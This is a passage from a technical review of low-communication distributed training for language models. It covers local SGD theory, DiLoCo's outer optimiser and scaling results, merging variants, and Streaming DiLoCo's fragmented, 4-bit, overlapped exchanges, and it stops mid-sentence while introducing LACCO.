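Woodworth, Patel and Srebro (2020), in *Minibatch vs Local SGD for Heterogeneous Distributed Learning*, asked when local SGD does better than large-batch SGD. They measure heterogeneity by ζ, the typical size of the workers' own gradients at the joint optimum. If ζ is zero, this point is optimal for every worker. In the two-worker calculation, ζ is 0.75. They prove a lower bound on the error of local SGD. For any numbers of workers, rounds and local steps, there are problems on which local SGD does at least this badly, whatever fixed step size it uses. Once ζ exceeds LD/√R,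 the bound contains the full LD²/R plus an additional noise term. Local SGD is then worse than large-batch SGD in the worst case, and raising H doesn't change that.

This happens at a modest level of heterogeneity. With H = 24, the two-site run has 2,083 exchanges, so the limit is LD/46, where LD is the largest gradient the joint loss could have at the start of training. The workers' disagreement at the optimum would have to stay below about 2% of LD. For the two workers with one parameter, the disagreement exceeds the limit after nine exchanges, close to the eighth, where H = 1 overtook H = 10. The match is this close partly by luck, since the formula leaves out constant factors.

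A lower bound describes the worst problems, and ordinary ones might be easier. Woodworth and colleagues tested this on pictures of handwritten digits. They set up 25 tasks, each to distinguish one even digit from one odd digit, and gave each of 25 workers a mixture of data from its own task and all the others. They varied the proportions to make the workers' data more or less alike, and tuned the step size separately for each method and setting. Local SGD did worse than large-batch SGD unless the data were very similar and H was large, while large-batch SGD performed about equally well at every level of similarity. The model was simple and had a convex loss, so the experiment is better evidence about the theorem than about neural networks.

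The lower bound applies when the workers adopt the plain average of their models. They can avoid this bound by treating the average change as a direction and choosing a separate step size for moving in it. With both step sizes well chosen, the combined method is at least as good as the better of the two methods it combines, because it includes both as special cases. Woodworth and colleagues could not determine whether it can outperform both. DiLoCo takes this idea further with a separate outer optimiser.

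### Why similar curvature matters

Local SGD can need many exchanges even when all workers agree on the best parameters, as a simple example in Patel's thesis shows. Suppose a model has two parameters. Worker A's loss depends only on the first and worker B's only on the second, and some point is best for both. If each worker trains to convergence, A gets the first parameter exactly right and leaves the second unchanged, while B does the reverse. Averaging then moves each parameter only halfway to its best value. The error therefore halves with each exchange, and more local training between exchanges can't make it fall faster.

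In this case, the workers could double the average change and finish in one round, but Patel gives a harder example where no choice of the two step sizes helps. *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning* (2024) proves that, if we assume only that the workers share an optimum, an accelerated form of large-batch SGD has the best possible worst-case guarantee. A shared optimum therefore can't explain why local SGD often does so well in practice.

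The two workers' losses in the counterexample are lowest at the same point but curve in different directions. Patel's analysis therefore adds a second measure, τ, the largest difference between the curvatures of any two workers' losses. Suppose the model also has a third parameter, along which both losses curve steeply and equally. Local steps find the best value of that parameter almost at once, and only the first two parameters need many exchanges. The smaller τ is, the more local steps can achieve between exchanges.

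Earlier positive results had implicitly relied on workers having similar curvature. Woodworth and colleagues showed that local SGD can beat large-batch SGD if the workers' gradients stay close to each other everywhere, not only at the optimum. Patel proves that quadratic losses can satisfy this condition only if all workers have exactly the same curvature.

Patel, Stich and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Smoothness Constant?*, extended the advantage to convex losses in general. According to their theorem, local SGD improves on large-batch SGD if H is large and three other conditions hold, again leaving out constant factors:

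- τ is below L/√R, so the workers' curvatures are similar.
- ζ is below LD/√R, so they nearly agree on the optimum.
- σ is below LD√(H/R), so the gradients are not too noisy.

All three conditions become stricter as the number of exchanges grows. For the two-site run, the first two again limit the differences to about 2%, and the third limits the noise to about 11% of LD. A larger H relaxes only the third. So the theorem favours local SGD mainly when exchanges are few, which is when a developer needs it most.

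Outside quadratic problems, similar curvature across workers does not fully prevent drift. Patel and colleagues construct a loss that curves more sharply on one side of a point than on the other. All workers have the same curvature at any given point, so τ is zero, but differences in their data move them to opposite sides. There they take local steps under different curvature, and their average drifts away from the optimum in every round.

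A developer who keeps all the data in one place can avoid most of these difficulties by shuffling it before dividing it among the sites. All workers then draw from the same distribution, so ζ and τ are zero apart from chance differences. This is one of the theory's most useful conclusions, and shuffling takes little effort unless a law or contract requires certain data to stay in certain places.

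Worst-case theory gives local SGD only modest support. *The Minimax Complexity of Distributed Optimization* (Woodworth, 2021) gives the first guarantees under which local SGD improves on simple baselines, but also shows that it is not optimal in general. Patel adds that, for identical data, local SGD beats large-batch SGD only in cases where a single worker on its own would too. Patel finds this surprising, because local SGD often does better than both in practice. Patel thinks the gap probably arises because the theory models identical data too simply.

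### Can local steps produce a better model?

The comparisons so far have been based on how well the model fits its training data. Some researchers argue that local steps also improve generalisation, which is how well a model performs on data not used in training. Patel highlights work by Gu and colleagues on this question and offers an explanation based on the two-worker calculation.

Suppose worker B's curvature is 9 instead of 3, perhaps because some of its data are faulty. With H = 1 the model settles at 0.90, very close to B's own optimum. With H = 10 it settles at 0.61. However steep B's loss is, its local steps can't take the model past B's optimum, so a longer interval limits B's influence. In a model with many parameters, the same effect weakens the update along every direction in which one worker's loss is unusually steep, which leaves more weight to directions in which the workers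 agree.

This helps only if three conditions hold. The learning rate times H must be large enough for the steep worker to get most of the way to its optimum. The workers' curvatures must differ, since otherwise the weights don't change. And the steep directions must be misleading, because if B's data are sound, the move from 0.90 to 0.61 is an error. The evidence is the mathematics of quadratic losses and a simulation with one outlying worker, and Patel says only that the effect "may lead to better generalization in practice". This mechanism should be weak for a language model trained on well-shuffled text, because shuffling removes the differences it depends on. Any improvement there would need another cause, such as the noise in each worker's separate steps.

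### From the theorems to a setting for H

A developer can apply these formulas to the two-site example, which runs for 50,000 steps. For Stich's formula, we assume that each site's batch of 2 million tokens consists of 1,000 texts of 2,000 tokens each. The second column of results shows what would change with eight sites.

| Result | H for 2 workers | H for 8 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Stich, strongly convex, one text per batch | 158 | 79 |
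| Stich, strongly convex, 1,000 texts per batch | 5 | 2 or 3 |
| Khaled and colleagues, identical data, convex | 80 | 10 |
| Khaled and colleagues, identical data, strongly convex, κ = 1,000 | 26 | 7 |
| Khaled and colleagues, different data, convex | 9 | 4 |

The value of 1,000 for κ is a guess. If κ were 10, the fourth row would give 2,501 for two workers, and if it were 100,000, it would give 1, which means no local steps. All the formulas also leave out constant factors, and Stich warns that such limits may be crude for practical purposes.

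The rows do agree on the direction in which H should change. It should be smaller when there are more workers and when their data differ, and it can be larger in a longer run. An engineer can act on this without experience of training models, for example by shuffling the data or by exchanging more often after adding a site. But nobody could use these formulas to choose between H = 5 and H = 80, and the choice matters because the machines compute 56% of the time with H = 5 and 95% with H = 80.

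More careful mathematics alone would not close this gap, because several assumptions fail for language models. The first is convexity, which ensures that the loss of an averaged model is no higher than the average loss of the models that went into it. This does not hold for neural networks, where averaging two good models can produce a poor one if they have moved too far apart. Some theorems do cover non-convex losses, and Stich cites one by Yu and colleagues that permits an H of the order of T^(1/4)/M^(3/4), about 9 in the example. But such theorems generally guarantee only that the gradient becomes small, which can happen at a good model or a mediocre one.

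The theorems also assume plain SGD, while developers of language models use AdamW or Muon. With these optimisers, each worker builds up its own running averages as well as its own model, and the workers need a rule for handling the averages at each exchange. The drift also changes, because with AdamW's adaptive step sizes a worker with a steeper loss no longer takes longer steps, so the two-worker calculation doesn't directly apply.

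Finally, a developer would have to know L, σ, ζ, τ and κ. These describe the worst case over all possible parameters, but a run passes through only a tiny part of that space, and the curvature and noise there change during training. To find a good H for a model with 10 billion parameters, a developer has to train models, probably smaller ones first, with several values of H and compare the results.

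## Combining the workers' changes: DiLoCo and its settings

At the end of each round, local SGD replaces the shared model with the average of the workers' models. DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) instead treats the workers' average change as a gradient and passes it to a second optimiser, which determines how far the shared model moves. Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind first tested the method in *DiLoCo* (2023).

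### One round of DiLoCo

1. Every worker copies the shared parameters w.
2. Each worker takes H steps with AdamW on its own share of the data and arrives at its own parameters w_m.
3. Each worker computes its outer gradient, Δ_m = w − w_m, and an all-reduce averages these over all M workers to give Δ.
4. The outer optimiser, SGD with Nesterov momentum, updates a decaying sum b of past outer gradients and then the shared parameters:

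b ← μb + Δ

w ← w − γ(μb + Δ)

Here γ is the outer learning rate and μ the momentum. Douillard and colleagues settled on γ = 0.7 and μ = 0.9.

The workers exchange one number per parameter, as in local SGD. Each worker keeps its own AdamW running averages from one round to the next. Douillard and colleagues also tried sharing those averages, which tripled the traffic without a significant improvement.

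Suppose a model has one parameter, w = 10, and two workers end a round at 9.0 and 8.6. The average outer gradient is 1.2, so plain averaging would give 8.8. In DiLoCo's first round, the momentum buffer b is 1.2 and the step is 0.7 × (0.9 × 1.2 + 1.2) ≈ 1.6. This moves the shared model to 8.4, further from 10 than either worker's result. If later rounds kept producing the same outer gradient, b would grow towards 12 and the step towards 8.4, which is seven times the workers' average movement. In general, this multiple is γ/(1 − μ), where γ is the outer learning rate and μ is the momentum coefficient.

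When γ = 1 and μ = 0, the outer update is plain averaging, because it sets the new parameters to w − Δ, the mean of the workers' parameters. If the workers also use SGD for their local steps, the algorithm is local SGD.

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) point out in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* that the "outer gradient", despite its name, is generally not the gradient of any function, so theorems about Nesterov's method don't automatically apply to it.

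### Descent from federated averaging

DiLoCo's direct ancestor is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues published in 2017 for training on phones whose owners keep their data private. Researchers had already invented periodic averaging several times, and Charles and colleagues trace it back to 1993. Hsu and colleagues in 2019 and Reddi and colleagues in 2021 added an outer optimiser to federated averaging. Huo and colleagues used Nesterov momentum in the outer optimiser in 2020, but with a one-layer network, two workers and an exchange every 20 steps.

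Douillard and colleagues used AdamW as the inner optimiser and raised H, the number of steps each worker takes between synchronisations, to the hundreds. They also used the method for a different purpose, to save bandwidth between data centres, where privacy is usually not a constraint.

### The first experiments

The 2023 experiments used models of 60, 150 and 400 million parameters, which are small by today's standards. In the main experiment, a 150-million-parameter model first trained normally for 24,000 steps on C4, a collection of web text. Eight workers then trained for 64,000 steps each and exchanged their changes every 500 steps, for a total of 128 exchanges. The measure was perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

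| Training after the first 24,000 steps | Data processed | Duration | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Data-parallel, batch eight times as large | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight workers | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One worker, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

The runs in the last three rows used the same amount of computing. DiLoCo did better than one large batch, with a five-hundredth of the exchanges, but worse than taking all the steps in sequence. The comparison may somewhat understate how well a large batch can do, because the paper lists a single inner learning rate and a batch eight times as large usually needs a different one.

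The results were less sensitive to H than expected from the theorems on local SGD. Increasing H from 50 to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Differences between the workers' data didn't raise the final perplexity either, which was 15.02 when each worker received texts on similar subjects and 15.08 when the data was divided randomly.

The choice of outer optimiser mattered more. Douillard and colleagues tried plain SGD, SGD with ordinary momentum, Adam and Nesterov momentum, each with five outer learning rates. Plain SGD and Adam did poorly, and Adam was unstable until they changed one of its constants. Nesterov momentum did best, so they chose it, though they could only guess why it did better.

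### Why outer momentum helps

A calculation with a quadratic loss makes plausible their guess that Nesterov's correction suits outer gradients spanning hundreds of steps. Suppose the loss is so flat in one direction that workers cover only 0.1% of the distance to the best value in a round. Successive outer gradients then point the same way along that direction, so momentum adds them up and the shared model approaches the best value about seven times as fast as with plain averaging.

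In a steep direction, the workers may reach the best value in every round. Plain averaging would then be perfect, but momentum overshoots. With DiLoCo's settings, an initial distance of 1 becomes −0.33, −0.46, −0.17 and 0.03 over four rounds, so the error soon dies out. Ordinary momentum, which uses b in place of μb + Δ, gives 0.30, −0.54, −0.92 and −0.62, and keeps oscillating for dozens of rounds. Long rounds give the workers time to converge in many such directions.

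Khaled, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD*, give a more general analysis for convex losses, identical data and SGD inside. For an outer optimiser without momentum, they prove that, apart from constant factors,

expected excess loss ≤ D²/(ηγT) + ησ² max(γ, 1)/M + η²Lσ²H.

These are the three terms of the 2019 bound for local SGD, with the outer learning rate γ added. The first term depends on the product ηγ, and the last term, the one from drift, depends only on the inner learning rate η. Halving η and doubling γ therefore cuts the drift to a quarter at the same speed, provided γ was already at least 1.

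The drawback is that stability requires ηL(1 + (γ − 1)H) ≤ 1/4 when γ ≥ 1. With H = 24, raising γ from 1 to 2 divides the largest permitted η by 25. Raising γ while lowering η thus moves the method from local SGD towards large-batch SGD. A large γ can compensate for an inner learning rate that is too small, but no change to the outer step can correct for one that is too large.

According to this bound, an outer learning rate below 1 never helps in the worst case, yet DiLoCo uses 0.7. Khaled and colleagues resolve the conflict with a second theorem, in which momentum replaces γ by γ/(1 − μ), making DiLoCo's effective outer rate 7. That doesn't explain why the best rate for plain SGD in the 2023 experiments was 0.5. Gradient noise may be the reason, since a further theorem suggests that rates below 1 can help when it dominates. In a test on 50-parameter quadratic problems, the best γ fell from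 1.0 to 0.1 as the noise increased.

Their third result concerns Nesterov's method itself. Without noise, the error falls as 1/R² instead of 1/R, where R is the number of exchanges. With noise, the main drift term falls as 1/R instead of 1/R^(2/3). For the two-site run with H = 24, which has 2,083 exchanges, this would make the term about 13 times smaller. However, momentum in the theorem grows from round to round, while DiLoCo keeps it at 0.9.

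Khaled and colleagues also trained language models with 150 million to 1 billion parameters, using AdamW as the inner optimiser. Nesterov momentum in the outer optimiser consistently beat plain averaging. This agrees with the theory, which came two years after Douillard and colleagues had found the same settings by trial.

In *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining*, Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon (2026) interpret outer momentum differently, as a way for workers that communicate with only a few others to reach agreement sooner.

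### How the loss changes with model size

The 2023 results did not show whether DiLoCo would work for larger models, or whether tuning it for them would be practical. Charles and colleagues addressed both questions with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many small runs and used to predict the result or the best settings of a larger one.

They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with 20 tokens per parameter, H = 30 and one, two, four or eight workers. For each combination they searched over the inner learning rate, the batch size and five outer learning rates. The workers shared one global batch, so every method processed the same number of tokens. In the 2023 experiments, extra workers had also meant extra data, which made dividing the work look less harmful than it was. They then trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, using settings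 predicted by the fitted laws.

The table gives DiLoCo's loss relative to data-parallel training for five of the nine sizes.

| Parameters | 1 worker | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not trained |
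| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not trained |

DiLoCo with one worker beats ordinary training at every model size, so the outer optimiser improves training even when there is no communication between workers to reduce. With several workers, this improvement offsets some of the damage from drift. With two workers, it outweighs the damage in models of 2.4 billion parameters or more.

DiLoCo's loss improves steadily relative to that of data-parallel training as models grow to 2.4 billion parameters. The evidence for larger models is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The fitted curves for data-parallel training and for DiLoCo with four workers cross at about 4 billion parameters, and at 10 billion they predict a loss about 0.4% lower for DiLoCo. In the actual run, its loss was 0.3% higher. Charles and colleagues describe their loss predictions as accurate to within a few percentage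 points, which is good for planning a run but too coarse to settle differences of a few tenths of a per cent.

The predicted settings cause similar uncertainty. With one worker and 10 billion parameters, DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.103 using settings from laws fitted separately for each number of workers, and 2.086 using settings from a joint law for all of them. Data-parallel training, which had only a separate fit, reached 2.090. The choice of fitting method therefore changed DiLoCo's loss by more than the gap between DiLoCo and data-parallel training.

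One of these runs matches the two-site example, with 10 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens and two workers. Under most assumptions, the theorems on local SGD put H somewhere between 5 and 80. The run shows that H = 30 can work at this size without raising the loss. With H = 30, the machines in the example would compute 88% of the time, and the 50,000 steps would take 2.6 days. However, the researchers took their batch size from a fitted law, so the result carries over only if the example's 4 million tokens per step is close to the best batch size.

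### Batch size, outer learning rate and H

DiLoCo also tolerates larger batches. According to the fitted laws, the best global batch for a 10-billion-parameter model is about three times as large with two DiLoCo workers as with data-parallel training, and four to five times as large with four workers. A run can therefore use more machines at once and finish sooner, even on a fast network. Under the joint law, the best global batch grows by about 27% each time the number of workers doubles, so each worker's share shrinks by more than a third.

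The outer learning rate was the easiest setting to transfer. From 335 million parameters upwards, the best value depended on the number of workers but not on the size of the model, so a developer can find it on a small model and reuse it on larger ones. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) did this with two workers, tuning the rate to 0.4 at small scale and using that value for every size.

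The best outer rate also rose with H. Charles and colleagues found this surprising, since workers that train alone for longer drift further apart, which seems to call for a lower outer rate. For a fixed inner learning rate, the stability condition of Khaled and colleagues also permits less outer acceleration as H grows. But that condition is for a worst-case guarantee, and the best setting for a real model can lie outside it. Douillard and colleagues found that the workers' outer gradients became more alike with longer rounds, perhaps because the noise of individual steps averaged out. This may explain why the best outer rate rose.

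Charles and colleagues tried values of H from 1 to 300. The loss was highest at H = 1, where the workers exchange most often. Above H = 1, the loss rose with H, but it rose less for larger models. Training with H = 1 differs from data-parallel training because the outer optimiser still adds its momentum on top of AdamW after every step.

In *Smoothing DiLoCo with Primal Averaging for Faster Training of LLMs*, Defazio, Mishchenko and colleagues (2025) see this as a design flaw. H sets both how often workers communicate and how much training goes into each application of momentum. A developer who lowers H to take advantage of a faster link may therefore end up with a worse model.

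### Changing the optimisers and the averaging rule

Defazio and colleagues separate the two jobs of H. Their method, generalised primal averaging, works with a single worker and drops the rounds altogether. It keeps a fast-moving model z and a smoothed model x, and at every step it computes the gradient g at a point y between them:

y = μ_y x + (1 − μ_y) z

z ← z − ηg

x ← μ_x x + (1 − μ_x) z

One constant sets how smooth x is, and the other sets where to take the gradient. On a model with 160 million parameters, single-worker DiLoCo reached AdamW's final loss in up to 6.3% fewer steps, but brought no gain with rounds of 128 steps. Primal averaging needed 8.7% fewer steps than AdamW, and about 10% fewer on models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. It also stores one extra copy of the model, while DiLoCo stores two. Primal averaging doesn't reduce traffic, so its contribution to distributed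 training is mainly the explanation that part of DiLoCo's success comes from averaging over time, which is unrelated to the distance between machines.

MuLoCo, which Thérien and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces AdamW with Muon as the inner optimiser. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier finding: MuLoCo scales better with the number of workers, can use larger batches and tolerates tighter limits on communication. In the 2026 paper's tests with eight workers and a 178-million-parameter model, MuLoCo's loss was more than 2% below DiLoCo's.

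They mainly asked whether something better than a plain average could combine the outer gradients. A similar problem arises in model merging, where people try to combine the abilities of several versions of one model, each fine-tuned for a different task, in a single model. The usual technique adds up the changes from each fine-tuning, which is what DiLoCo does in every round if its outer optimiser is plain SGD.

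Most merging rules did no better than averaging. With eight workers and plain SGD as the outer optimiser, averaging gave a loss of 2.990. Two rules that discard part of each worker's changes gave 2.997 and 2.993, and got worse the more they discarded. A rule that removes the overlap between workers' changes gave 3.160. Only Iso-C improved on averaging, with a loss of 2.929. It splits the averaged change to each weight matrix into independent directions, each with its own strength, and sets all the strengths to their mean. Most of the benefit came from weakening the few strongest directions.

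With Nesterov momentum added, Horoi and colleagues call the method IsoLoCo. These are its losses for the 178-million-parameter model, for which data-parallel AdamW reached 2.881:

| Workers | DiLoCo | IsoLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.869 | 2.842 |
| 8 | 2.950 | 2.889 |
| 32 | 3.077 | 2.992 |
| 128 | 3.355 | 3.160 |

IsoLoCo's advantage grows with the number of workers but shrinks as rounds get longer. With eight workers it was 0.061 at H = 30 and 0.017 at H = 240, so IsoLoCo helps least on the slowest links, which need the longest rounds. At 1 billion parameters and H = 30 it was 0.029. Some of the improvement has little to do with combining workers' changes, since IsoLoCo beats AdamW even with one worker. Muon also evens out the directions of an update, and with eight workers MuLoCo and IsoLoCo did about equally well. With 32 or more workers, using both gave the lowest loss.

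Outer momentum isn't essential either. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes SparseLoCo, a variant that drops it and relies on error feedback, which takes what compression left out of one message and adds it to the next.

### What decides each setting

A developer who wants to use DiLoCo has to choose six things, and the available knowledge differs for each.

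| Setting | What theory contributes | What decides it in practice |
|---|---|---|
| H | Which way to move it when workers or data change | A network calculation for the lowest useful value, a sweep for the highest harmless one |
| Outer learning rate | An effective rate of at least 1, unless noise dominates | A sweep on a small model, for the intended H and number of workers |
| Outer momentum | Faster convergence for convex losses | A sweep, or the customary 0.9 |
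| Number of workers | Averaging reduces noise but not drift | Where the machines are, with a fitted law for the expected loss |
| Inner learning rate and batch size | Limits that depend on unknown constants | A fitted scaling law |
| Inner optimiser | Very little, as the proofs assume SGD | Complete training runs |

Systems knowledge alone is enough for only part of the first and fourth rows. Charles and colleagues simulate the link speed needed to keep the machines computing half of the time when training a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. Data-parallel training needs 126.5 Gbps, while DiLoCo with H = 100 needs 2.0 Gbps. Their simulator uses the model's size and the time per step, and requires no training.

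The fitted laws save most of the tuning at full size, but Charles and colleagues needed a large grid of runs to fit them. The laws hold for AdamW, H = 30 and one type of model. When the team left out the 2.4-billion-parameter runs and used the joint law to predict the best settings for that size, the predicted inner learning rate and batch size were typically off by about 20%. An engineer can copy published settings, but needs experience with training to judge whether a new run is similar enough to the old ones.

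### Signs of a bad setting

A jump in the loss just after an exchange may mean that the outer step is too large. In the steep direction of the quadratic example, where workers reach the best value every round, the swings grow without limit once the outer learning rate exceeds about 1.36 at a momentum of 0.9. A developer can check by comparing the loss of the workers' models before the exchange with that of the shared model after it. But some jumps aren't faults. Douillard and colleagues saw perplexity spike when they switched from ordinary training to DiLoCo, and traced it to the warm-up of the inner learning rate, although the warm-up helped in the end. They also saw temporary spikes when they deliberately dropped some of the workers' messages.

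The gap between DiLoCo's loss and that of data-parallel training can widen as workers are added, which is hard to notice because each run looks normal on its own. In Horoi and colleagues' tests, DiLoCo's loss was 2.4% higher with eight workers, 6.8% higher with 32 and 16.5% higher with 128. The global batch stayed at 524,000 tokens, so each of the 128 workers had only two texts of 2,048 tokens per step. Gradients from so little text are very noisy, and a larger global batch might narrow the gap. Testing this requires a data-parallel run for comparison, which a developer with slow links cannot easily do at full size. The comparison can be done with small models, but they probably exaggerate the problem, since the gap tends to be larger for them.

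Damage can also stay hidden until fine-tuning. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) added DiLoCo to nanochat, a small open-source program that covers every stage of building a chatbot. They trained a model of about 550 million parameters with H = 100 on eight GPUs, each acting as a worker. The loss fell smoothly during pretraining, and the model scored 0.179 on a collection of basic tests, compared with 0.207 for the ordinary version.

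After further training on dialogues and fine-tuning, the ordinary model scored 33% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. The DiLoCo model scored 24.7%, about what guessing would achieve. When the researchers took the model pretrained with DiLoCo and did all the later training in the ordinary way, it scored 24.5%, so the problem probably arose during pretraining.

Acker and colleagues attribute this to "irreversible representation drift", meaning that the workers' internal representations moved apart and averaging them produced something incoherent. They offer this as a hypothesis and did not measure the representations. Poorly chosen settings are at least as likely an explanation. They report that the pretraining loss was 0.15 to 0.20 above the ordinary model's and consider this consistent with earlier work. But Charles and colleagues found a gap of only 0.045 for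 eight workers and a model of the same size, with H = 30. By their scaling law, a gap as large as nanochat's would be expected from a model about half the size.

Acker and colleagues took their settings from the same scaling study, but they used a longer interval between synchronisations and a mixture of AdamW and Muon as the inner optimiser, and the study had tested neither Muon nor fine-tuning. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that pretraining with a later variant does not hinder post-training, which is further evidence against a general defect in the method. The nanochat result is still a useful warning about copying settings. The loss curve was smooth, and the only early sign of trouble was the gap to a baseline that many users of DiLoCo would not have.

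## Sending the model in pieces and to fewer partners

A longer synchronisation interval reduces the total traffic of a run but not the size of each exchange. In the two-site example with H = 24, the link is idle for 96 seconds while the machines compute, then carries 160 gigabits in 16 seconds while they wait. Sending the same data evenly over the 96 seconds of computing would need only 1.7 Gbps. If the machines still stopped for each exchange, a 1.7 Gbps link would keep them waiting for 96 seconds each time, and they would compute for only half of the run. Keeping them computing 95% of the time would need a link of about 32 Gbps, which would be idle for most of the run.

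*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) removed this peak with three changes to DiLoCo. The workers exchange the model in pieces at different times, keep training during each exchange, and send each number in 4 bits.

### One fragment at a time

The pieces are called fragments, and the workers exchange them at staggered steps. With 24 fragments and H = 24, the workers exchange the first fragment after steps 24, 48 and 72, the second after steps 25, 49 and 73, and so on. Every fragment still gets 24 local steps between exchanges, so the total traffic stays the same, but the workers now send one fragment at every step instead of the whole model every 24 steps.

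In the example, the average fragment is 160/24 = 6.7 gigabits. With a 1.7 Gbps link, the machines can exchange it during the next 4-second training step without stopping. Sending 4 bits per number lowers the requirement to 0.4 Gbps, about a hundredth of the 40 Gbps that exact data-parallel training needed.

Douillard and colleagues estimated the effect of each change with a simulator that models computation and traffic layer by layer. The table gives the link speeds in Gbps for a 10-billion-parameter model with steps of 0.8 seconds and H = 100.

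| Method | Computing 80% of the time | Computing 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 222.3 | 268.3 |
| DiLoCo | 7.5 | 33.9 |
| With fragments | 5.2 | 13.3 |
| With fragments and one step of overlap | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| The same, with 4-bit numbers | 0.9 | 1.4 |

Such a table can't show whether the model still learns well, because sending it in fragments changes the update. When the workers average one fragment, their copies of all the others differ, so the shared model combines fragments averaged at different times. Douillard and colleagues found that a model assembled this way works. With 500 million parameters, it had a loss of 2.67, compared with 2.68 for the average of the workers' current models and 2.77 for a single worker's model.

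Smaller fragments lower the peak bandwidth, but fragment size also affects learning, so Douillard and colleagues measured the loss for several sizes before choosing three layers per fragment. They also tested an alternative in which workers train only the layers they will exchange next and freeze the rest. This raised the loss from 2.67 to 3.21, because most of the model was not learning at any given time.

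Sending whole layers makes traffic uneven when a model has fewer layers than there are steps between exchanges. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, which uses 24 fragments and H = 24, therefore compares dividing a model by layer, by individual weight matrix, and into groups of matrices packed to be as equal in size as possible. In tests with a 2-billion-parameter model, the packed version averaged 54.4 on text, against 55.3 for layers and 55.4 for single matrices, but it did best on images, with 37.6 against 35.5 and 35.8. One test of yes-or-no questions accounts for more than half of its deficit on text. The team judged the three about equal in quality, so they chose the packed version for its low peak traffic.

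Even packed fragments differ in size, because the embedding table, which turns words into lists of numbers, stays in one piece. If it held a tenth of the parameters in the two-site example, sending it within one step would require 4 Gbps of bandwidth, or 1 Gbps with 4 bits per value. The team also tried splitting individual matrices, which would remove this peak in bandwidth. The resulting models were competitive, but the team left the method out to keep the code simple and easy to debug.

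### Four bits per number

A 4-bit number in Streaming DiLoCo has one bit for the sign and three for the exponent, so it can represent little more than eight powers of two and their negatives. The workers compute in 32 bits, round their outer gradients to 4 bits just before sending them, and use 32 bits again to add up the gradients they receive.

Douillard and colleagues found no loss of quality from this rounding. Setting some values to zero instead, which also shortens the message, did clearly worse, especially when they chose the values at random. In later tests for *Decoupled DiLoCo*, 4 bits raised the validation loss by 0.09% compared with 16 bits, while 2 bits raised it by 32% and 1 bit by 83%. Researchers could not have predicted from the properties of the network where the loss would start to rise sharply.

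With all three changes and H = 100, Streaming DiLoCo matched data-parallel training on a 1-billion-parameter model. After 25 billion tokens, its loss was 2.66, compared with 2.67 for data-parallel training, and after 250 billion both reached 2.45. The shorter run exchanged 1.1 terabytes instead of 441. H accounts for a factor of 100 in this 400-fold reduction, and the shorter numbers account for a factor of 4. Sending the model in fragments lowers only the peak communication, here by a factor of 8. These runs used two workers. With four workers and twice the global batch, the loss was 2.73 after 25 billion tokens and 2.47 after 250 billion.

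### Merging a late result

When the average of a fragment arrives, each worker has already trained that fragment further. The worker has to combine its own newer version with the shared one:

new value = α × worker's value + (1 − α) × shared value

Suppose, as in the earlier DiLoCo example, that a parameter starts at 10, two workers bring it to 9.0 and 8.6, and the outer optimiser moves the shared value to 8.4. During the exchange, the first worker continues to 8.9 and the second to 8.5. With α = 0, both adopt 8.4 and lose the updates they made during the exchange. With α = 0.5, they continue from 8.65 and 8.45, which keeps half of those updates but leaves their copies different. With α = 1, they would continue from 8.9 and 8.5, and the exchange would have no effect.

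At α = 0, with H = 24 and a delay of two steps, the workers discard a twelfth of their local updates to each fragment. Douillard and colleagues tested the effect on the model by varying the delay from 1 to 20 steps. The loss rose by less than 0.2% for delays of up to 10 steps. Their simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model showed little further gain in computing time beyond 5 steps, and they recommend 5 as the limit.

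The best α also came from experiments. An α of 0.5 was useful with two workers and a delay of at least 10 steps, but *Decoupled DiLoCo* found 0 best with more workers. The paper attributes this to one worker's progress mattering less when the shared value contains the work of many. An engineer can therefore calculate the shortest delay that a link permits, but needs training runs to find the longest delay that the model tolerates and the right way to merge.

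### Delays as long as a whole round

If the exchange could last for all H steps of the next round, the workers could send the whole model in one piece over a slow link. In the two-site example, they would have 96 seconds, so 1.7 Gbps would be enough. Sending the model in fragments needs the same bandwidth, but the delay is one step instead of 24. A full round of overlap mainly helps when latency is high or irregular, or when the fragments don't keep the link busy.

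The simplest version applies each average outer gradient one round late. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* reports that this raised the loss of a 500-million-parameter model from 2.67 to 3.01, or to 2.73 with a lower outer learning rate. The paper's improvement, the eager update, uses the fact that each worker already has its own latest outer gradient. Worker m applies

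(its own new outer gradient + the other workers' previous outer gradients) / M.

With two workers and H = 30, eager updates gave a loss of 2.69. The exchange could last 2.4 seconds instead of the 0.08 seconds of a single step. Allowing two full rounds brought the loss back up to 2.73. Eager updates worked in these experiments, but the paper leaves a theory of their convergence to future work.

They have a weakness that two workers hardly reveal. Only 1/M of each update is new, and every worker applies a different one, so the copies drift apart. Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *LACCO*, avoid both problems by keeping two versions of the shared model, a main one and a lookahead one. Training alternates between two stages:

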